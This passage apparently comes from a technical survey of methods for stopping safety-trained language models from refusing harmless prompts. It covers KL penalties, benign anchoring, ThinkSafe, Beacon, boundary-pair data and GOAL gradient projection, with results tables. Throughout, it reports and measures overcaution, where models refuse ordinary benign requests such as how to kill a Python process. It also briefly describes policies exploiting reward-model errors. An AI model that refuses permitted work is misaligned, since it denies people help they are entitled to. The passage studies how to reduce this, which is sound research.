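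Some evidence supports the opposite view. Kimi K2.5 used judged rewards for general tasks, including chat, under the same objective with no fixed reference. Its developers used several alternative scoring rubrics to make the judges harder to exploit. GLM-5 combined rules, reward models and language-model judges in its general training, and the account of that stage doesn't mention a KL term. Such training can therefore produce capable chat models. But neither report relates false refusals to the choice of penalty, so this evidence doesn't show that the penalty was unnecessary for limiting overrefusal.

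The need for a reference penalty depends largely on how the reward treats benign prompts. If engineers know which training prompts are harmful, they can reward refusals on those and answers on the rest. The reward is then nearly verifiable, apart from mislabelled prompts and mistakes in detecting refusals. A reference penalty would matter less on the training prompts, though it might still help on prompts unlike them. Dropping the penalty seems much riskier with a general-purpose reward model whose errors on borderline prompts nobody has measured.

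### Objections to KL as a control

Maity (2026) argues in *SAFE* that a policy can stay within an acceptable KL and still become unstable, for instance by losing almost all variety in its responses. Maity also found that sampling noise can make the KL estimate negative, which causes a controller to wrongly relax the penalty. In one run, the estimate rose from −0.09 nats per token at step 1,400 to 0.12 at step 1,450 and 2.89 at step 1,550, by which point the reward had fallen from 0.71 to 0.41.

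Maity's first remedy was a penalty that applies only above a threshold and grows when the KL is rising. On a 3-billion-parameter model, it cut the share of steps with a KL above 0.2 from 56% with PPO to 29%, but the average reward was slightly lower, and the value model's loss spiked 1,256 times instead of 28. The full method also monitors entropy, a measure of variety, and adjusts the threshold with a PID controller. It raised the average training reward from PPO's 0.689 to 0.725.

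The misleading estimates are a problem with measurement, and more samples or an exact sum over the vocabulary would largely fix them. The loss of variety is a better objection, though KL does register some of it. Reverse KL can be written as

KL(π || π_ref) = −E[ log π_ref(y) ] − H(π)

where the average is over the policy's responses and H is its entropy. If entropy falls, the KL rises unless the policy also moves to responses that the reference policy finds more likely. For example, a model that always repeats a response with a starting probability of 50% diverges by only 0.7 nats, and a loose budget would miss it.

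A KL penalty can also fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a worthless response has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference policy, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. A policy that produces it once in 1,000 responses gains 10 points of average reward, while its KL divergence from the reference rises by only about 0.09 nats. The penalty barely discourages this because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the response's reference probability. The usual remedy is to limit the reward. A judge that scores responses from 0 to 1 can't make an error of 10,000 points, though it can still score refusals higher than answers.

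Another option is to replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. The choice hardly matters for small changes, where Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization finds that KL is about half the variance of the probability ratio and chi-squared is about equal to that variance. The two divergences differ more as the policy moves further from the reference, as this table shows for a prompt with a 2% starting refusal rate.

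| Refusal rate after training | Reverse KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.27 | 11.8 |
| 100% | 3.9 | 49 |

Chi-squared penalizes extreme changes far more heavily than KL does, and its penalty for the worthless response above would be extremely large. It is also harder to estimate, because a few responses with very high ratios dominate the average. It shares KL's main weakness for this purpose, since it penalizes changes in tone as well as refusals.

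*Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL by good and bad responses, which suggests a more selective penalty. Engineers could split it by refusals and answers, as the bound on refusals does, and penalise only the shift between those two groups. The pull back towards the reference would then be β times the change in the log-odds of refusal, regardless of changes in wording. This pull is zero at the start, so even this penalty would do little to resist the first few false refusals.

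Engineers who can measure that shift during training could constrain the refusal rate itself, using the same learned multiplier with a limit of, for example, 5% of benign prompts. They would then not have to rely on a budget in nats, which is only loosely connected to refusals. But this method requires a refusal detector in the training loop, and the policy may learn to meet the limit by giving evasive answers that the detector doesn't count.

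## Separate budgets for harmful and benign prompts

A single divergence budget weights divergence equally on harmful and benign prompts, although engineers want safety training to change only the model's responses to harmful ones. They can give each kind of prompt its own budget, or use benign anchoring, which penalises divergence on benign prompts only. Several methods from 2026 use anchoring, and some of the resulting models refuse very few harmless prompts. Anchoring explains only part of that result, because the same methods also change the training data or the rewards.

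### Why one cap restricts the wrong prompts

Suppose half the prompts are harmful and half are benign, and the reference policy refuses 50% of the harmful ones and 2% of the benign ones. Raising harmful refusals to 98% takes at least 0.6 nats on the harmful prompts. On the benign prompts, the earlier budget of 0.084 nats would keep refusals below 10%.

No single cap on the overall average can both leave enough room for the safety training and guarantee that the model refuses at most 10% of benign prompts. A cap of 0.34 nats leaves enough room, but a run could use all of it on the benign half and refuse a third of those prompts. Guaranteeing the 10% limit would require an overall cap of 0.042 nats, and the model could then refuse at most 70% of the harmful prompts. Separate caps of 0.6 nats on harmful prompts and 0.084 nats on benign ones meet both requirements.

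Penalties can also be set separately for harmful and benign prompts. In the earlier example, where refusing earns four extra points on harmful prompts and one on benign prompts, a beta of 0.25 on all prompts gave a benign refusal rate of 53%. Keeping beta at 0.25 on harmful prompts but raising it to 2 on benign ones lowers that rate to 3%, while the model still refuses nearly every harmful prompt.

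Harmful prompts may not need a limit. In the dual-objective study, greater robustness to attacks was associated with larger shifts in token probabilities. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* tested the effect of halving the weight of harmful examples when fine-tuning Llama 2's 7B chat model. False refusals fell by 0 to 4 percentage points across five test sets, but the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 96% to 86%.

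### Training on the model's own responses

The simplest way to keep a model's responses to benign prompts from changing is to train it on its own responses. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) did this with reasoning models, sampling responses to benign prompts from a frozen copy of the model. For harmful prompts, it first added an instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. It then discarded any responses that the Llama Guard 3 classifier judged unsafe and fine-tuned the original model on the rest, without the added instruction.

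Their analysis gives the least divergence that such a filter requires. If α is the probability that a response from the reference policy passes the filter, then for any policy r that gives only passing responses,

KL( r || π_ref ) = −log α + KL( r || π_ref⁺ )

where π_ref⁺ is the reference policy restricted to passing responses. The second term is zero when r equals π_ref⁺, so the minimum is −log α. On a benign prompt where 99% of responses pass, that is 0.01 nats. On a harmful prompt where only 20% pass, it is 1.6 nats. The filter therefore produces something like two budgets without anyone having to set them. The refusal instruction adds some divergence on harmful prompts, because it changes which safe responses the model gives.

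Lee and colleagues also limit how far any score between 0 and 1, such as a refusal rate, can move on a benign prompt:

change in score ≤ (1 − α) + √( δ/2 )

Here δ is the KL from π_ref⁺ to the trained model. With α = 0.99 and δ = 0.02 nats, the refusal rate can rise by at most 11 percentage points. The square root in the bound comes from Pinsker's inequality. The exact KL formula for two outcomes, refusing or not refusing, is tighter and would limit a prompt that started with a 2% refusal rate to about 6%.

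On seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, ThinkSafe never raised the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts by more than 2 percentage points. DirectRefusal, an older method that trains the model to refuse immediately after a fixed piece of reasoning, raised it from 5.2% to 83.6% on the smallest Qwen3 model and from 0.4% to 37.6% on the 8-billion-parameter one. On the larger model, ThinkSafe also reduced harmful responses on HarmBench from 35% to 9%, while DirectRefusal reduced them to 24%.

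The harmful prompts did need the extra instruction. Without it, when the researchers kept only prompts to which the model gave five safe responses out of five, the 8-billion-parameter model became no safer. A prompt that gets a safe response half the time has only a 3% chance of passing this filter, so the filter removed most of the prompts on which the model needed to change.

A variant called ThinkSafe + KL explicitly anchors the model to its frozen reference by replacing the usual training loss on benign responses with the forward KL from the reference, calculated over the whole vocabulary at each token. On Qwen3-0.6B, this lowered the "safety average", which averages the harmful-response rates on three benchmarks and the refusal rate on XSTest, from 29.65% to 26.4%. The score on reasoning tests rose from 43.97% to 45.5%. Plain GRPO had a worse safety average, 37.0%, and took about six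 times as long.

That result gives little information about false refusals. XSTest refusals were already at 6.4%, so eliminating them would have lowered the average by only 1.6 points. At least half of the improvement must have come from fewer harmful responses.

### Beacon

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines benign anchoring with reinforcement learning in a method called Beacon. It starts from the fact that GRPO cannot learn from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. If a model responds safely to a harmful prompt 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight will contain no safe response.

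Beacon strengthens the safety training in two ways. It raises the probability of a known safe response to each harmful prompt, using responses from ThinkSafe's dataset. It also drops the quarter of each group with the least contrast in reward.

Two further parts of Beacon protect benign prompts. The first is a separate reward for each kind of prompt. A reward model scores every response for safety, utility and honesty. On harmful prompts only safety counts, while on benign prompts the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three. Suppose a needless refusal scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.7 for honesty, and a good answer scores 0.9 on each. Safety alone would favor the refusal by 0.1, but Beacon's rule gives the refusal 0.6 and the good answer 0.9.

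The second is the anchor. On benign prompts, the objective becomes

J_benign = J_GRPO − λ · KL( π || π_base )

where π_base is the model before safety training and λ is 1. The GRPO objective already includes a KL penalty with a weight of 1 on every prompt, so Beacon doubles the price of divergence on benign prompts instead of charging for it only there. It doesn't cap the divergence on either kind of prompt.

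The next table gives the results for four models. The DeepSeek models are smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| | XSTest refused: before | GRPO | Beacon | HarmBench harmful: before | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 35.1% | 27.7% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% | 57.0% | 31.9% | 30.9% |
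| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.4% | 25.6% | 0.4% | 52.3% | 18.8% | 20.9% |

On the last model, plain GRPO increased the number of safe XSTest prompts refused from 1 to 64 out of 250, while Beacon left it at 1. Plain GRPO was slightly safer on HarmBench, but Beacon was much safer on two other sets of harmful prompts. If the plain GRPO run used the same KL penalty as Beacon's base objective, then a uniform penalty of 1 did not prevent the increase in refusals of safe prompts.

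GRPO caused the most overrefusal where it most changed responses to harmful prompts. It left the smaller Qwen3 model's false refusals unchanged, but it also barely improved that model's safety.

### How much of the benefit came from anchoring

Chen and colleagues removed the parts of Beacon in turn on Qwen3-8B. These four runs all include both parts that strengthen safety training.

| Separate rewards | Benign anchoring | XSTest refused |
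|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14.4% |
| No | Yes | 7.8% |
| Yes | No | 6.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2% |

Anchoring alone and the rewards alone each roughly halved the false refusals. The gap between 7.8% and 6.6% is only three prompts, so the two look about equally useful. Together they removed nearly all of the false refusals. This comparison is the best evidence that anchoring itself helps, because the training prompts stayed the same and only the penalty changed.

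Beacon's stronger safety training caused most of the overrefusal in this test. Qwen3-8B's rate was 2.0% with plain GRPO and 14.4% with the stronger training. The researchers didn't repeat the test on the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so the rewards, the anchor or the use of known safe responses could be the main reason its rate fell from 25.6% to 0.4%.

Two of the table's safety figures also can't have come from the same calculation. The full method's figure, 1.88%, is the average of three harmful-response rates and the XSTest refusal rate. The figure for the run with neither protection is 2.36%, but that run's 14.4% refusal rate would by itself add 3.6 points to such an average. Some refusal rates, including 7.8%, don't correspond to a whole number of XSTest's 250 prompts. They may be averages over several runs, but Chen and colleagues give no measure of spread.

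### Drawing a boundary inside one topic

A civics tutor should refuse to write propaganda about an election but still answer factual questions about it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to make this distinction. They used cross-entropy on refusals of manipulative political requests, which makes each refusal more likely. They used forward KL from the frozen model on benign examples, as in ThinkSafe + KL.

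Without the benign examples, four epochs of training on about 40,000 political refusals raised the model's refusal rate on new manipulative requests from 9% to 85%. The share of unsafe responses to general harmful prompts fell from 26% to 0.1%, even though the training covered only politics. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. The bound on refusals implies that it moved at least 2.3 nats from its reference policy, on average, on those prompts.

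To sharpen the boundary, the researchers built pairs of prompts on the same subject. In one pair about the Australian Border Force, the benign prompt asks what role the agency played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that its enforcement of the policy was malicious. The test set contains 1,539 pairs, built from an older set of prompts than the one used for the training data.

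Adding about 5,000 benign halves of such pairs to the training data cut false refusals on the benign test prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also cut refusals of their harmful counterparts from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer benign prompts and correctly refused 64 fewer harmful ones, a ratio of about seven to one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each missed refusal could do.

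The researchers trained for up to 12 epochs and repeated three of the data mixes with a second random seed. These are the averages of the two seeds at epoch 12.

| | Refusals only | Refusals and the model's own benign answers | Refusals, another model's benign answers and boundary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative political requests refused | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.8% |
| Harmful half of test pairs refused | 95.6% | 89.8% | 87.4% |
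| Benign half of test pairs refused | 63.6% | 31.0% | 1.8% |
| XSTest safe prompts refused | 70.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Unsafe responses to general harmful prompts | 0.2% | 20.6% | 19.0% |

The refusal data in the first column came from a version of the pipeline that retried failed prompts, so the columns differ in their refusal data as well as their benign data.

The last row shows that, with anchoring, the model lost most of the general safety it had picked up from political refusals. Its rate of unsafe responses ended not far below the untrained model's 26%. The anchor kept refusals narrow even where wider refusals would have been useful. Anchoring need not cause this loss. ThinkSafe trained the same model on many kinds of harmful prompts, and the model's unsafe responses averaged 5.6% on the same three benchmarks, with 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts refused. Since an anchor limits both useful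 and unwanted spillover, the harmful training data has to cover every kind of harm the engineers want the model to refuse.

Differences between seeds were small compared with these effects. On the benign half of the pairs, seeds differed by at most 6.5 percentage points at any matched epoch, so the fall from 32.9% to 4.2% is very unlikely to be due to the seed.

The best stopping point depended on which borderline prompts the researchers looked at. In one mix without boundary pairs, XSTest refusals fell from 25.2% at epoch 4 to 13.2% at epoch 12, but false refusals on the political pairs were at 53% by epoch 12. In mixes without boundary pairs, those false refusals tended to rise with further training. General safety also tended to get worse in later epochs.

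### Data or divergence control

López-Ávila and colleagues used forward KL on every benign example, so they can't show how their data would have performed with an ordinary loss. They did vary the data while keeping the loss fixed. One set of 5,000 benign examples came from SafeChain, a dataset of responses by a larger model. For a second set, they used almost exactly the same prompts but with Qwen3-8B's own responses, after checking that none was a refusal. At epoch 4, switching to Qwen3-8B's responses lowered XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, with a modest rise in unsafe responses.

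Data and divergence control are hard to separate here, so this result does not clearly show that data matters more. Forward KL is an average over responses from the reference policy. On another model's responses, the loss still keeps next-token predictions close to the reference policy's, but partly in contexts that Qwen3-8B would rarely produce. Switching to the model's own responses makes the loss a much better estimate of the divergence it is meant to control. The check for refusals may also have helped, although a similar check made no significant difference to the boundary pairs.

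Average cross-entropy on responses sampled from the reference policy is lowest when the forward KL is zero, so ThinkSafe's ordinary version was already a form of benign anchoring. The explicit KL has the same effect with less noise, because it covers the whole vocabulary at each token.

Beacon's tests show that a stronger penalty helps when the data stays the same. The boundary pairs show that the choice of benign prompts determines which prompts the penalty helps with. A penalty isn't always necessary, since Xue and colleagues greatly reduced overrefusal with 248 well-matched examples and no KL term.

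A cleaner test would train with and without the KL term on both the model's own answers and another model's, and measure the divergence on borderline prompts outside the training data. Neither the Beacon experiments nor the boundary-pair study reports how many nats the models moved on benign prompts, so an engineer can't use their results to choose the size of a benign budget.

### Changing the direction of updates

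Engineers can also restrict the direction in which training moves a model instead of how far it moves. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* proposes GOAL, a method that fine-tunes a model on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers and 100 borderline prompts with answers.

Before training, GOAL computes the gradient for each harmful example and finds the ten directions that account for most of their combined size. These directions span the refusal subspace. During training, it removes from each borderline example's gradient g the part that lies in that subspace:

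g̃ = g − P g

where P is the projection onto the refusal subspace. The gradients for harmful and ordinary prompts stay as they are. A second component, a contrastive loss, pushes the internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts apart.

A helpful answer and a refusal to the same prompt share a lot, so an update that teaches the model to answer can also make the refusal more likely. Within the refusal subspace, the update raised the likelihood of the refusal more than that of the answer for 70% to 76% of the borderline prompts tested. Removing the part of the update in that subspace helps on those prompts and may slightly hurt on the others.

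The next table shows the results for Llama 2's 7B chat model. OKTest is a set of borderline prompts that were not used to build the training data.

| | OR-Bench hard prompts refused | OKTest prompts refused | Safe responses on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.5% | 24.0% | 96% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 34.0% | 7.7% | 96% |
| With projection only | 28.1% | 6.0% | 95% |
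| With contrastive loss only | 31.1% | 6.3% | 96% |
| GOAL (both) | 23.0% | 3.0% | 96% |

Correctly labelled borderline examples account for nearly four fifths of the total improvement on OR-Bench, and the two special components account for the rest. The results for the refusal margin, which is higher when the model leans towards refusing, are similar. Across three models, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the margin by 0.24 to 0.31, and projection lowered it by another 0.03 to 0.06. But the data wasn't enough on Gemma 7B, where ordinary fine-tuning increased refusals on OR-Bench from 38% to 42%, while GOAL reduced them to 30%.

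The gains held across five seeds on most of the test sets. Projection also did better than PCGrad, a general method that adjusts gradients only when they point in opposing directions. The gradients here often don't oppose each other, because the problem is what the helpful and refusing updates share.

Unlike a divergence budget, GOAL doesn't limit the total distance a model moves from its reference policy. It cut Llama 2's refusals on OR-Bench's hard prompts from 73.5% to 23%, which must have moved the model at least 0.55 nats on those prompts. A budget of 0.084 nats on benign prompts would have kept the refusal rate above 54%.

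### Where benign anchoring fails

Anchoring, like any budget, preserves overrefusal that the reference policy already has. The models in the Beacon and boundary-pair experiments refused at most 2% of XSTest's safe prompts before training, so their original behaviour was worth keeping. An early chat model like Llama 2 would need a different reference or a looser limit on the prompts it wrongly refuses.

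Filtering the reference policy's responses can help if the filter and the loss are both suitable. ThinkSafe's filter removes unsafe responses but keeps needless refusals, because they are safe. A filter that discards refusals would work better with cross-entropy than with a full KL penalty. Suppose the reference refuses a benign prompt 40% of the time. Cross-entropy on only the helpful responses teaches the model to stop refusing, which moves it 0.51 nats from the reference. A KL penalty on the same responses still teaches the model to copy the reference's next-token probabilities, including the 40% chance of starting with a refusal.

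Anchoring also depends on correct labels. If a harmful prompt is labeled benign, the anchor limits how much training can increase refusals of it. With a limit of 0.084 nats on that prompt, a model that refused it 10% of the time before training could refuse it at most 24% of the time afterwards. Such mistakes may be common on borderline prompts, since the safety experts in Neuwinger and colleagues' study agreed with only 65% of the benign labels. GOAL has the same weakness because it relies on identifying which training prompts are borderline.

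Even a correct set of benign prompts can't include every kind of borderline request. In the boundary-pair study, adding checked benign halves to one mix cut false refusals on the political pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, but refusals on XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, stayed at 13.2%. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, false refusals on the pairs fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while XSTest refusals rose from 18.0% to 19.2%.

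López-Ávila and colleagues tried to fill this gap with about 12,000 benign prompts containing alarming words or topics. These prompts sharply reduced refusals on XSTest, but ten of their 18 types correspond to XSTest's own ten categories. The result therefore shows that anchoring works on the kinds of prompt engineers think to include, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will answer kinds they have missed.
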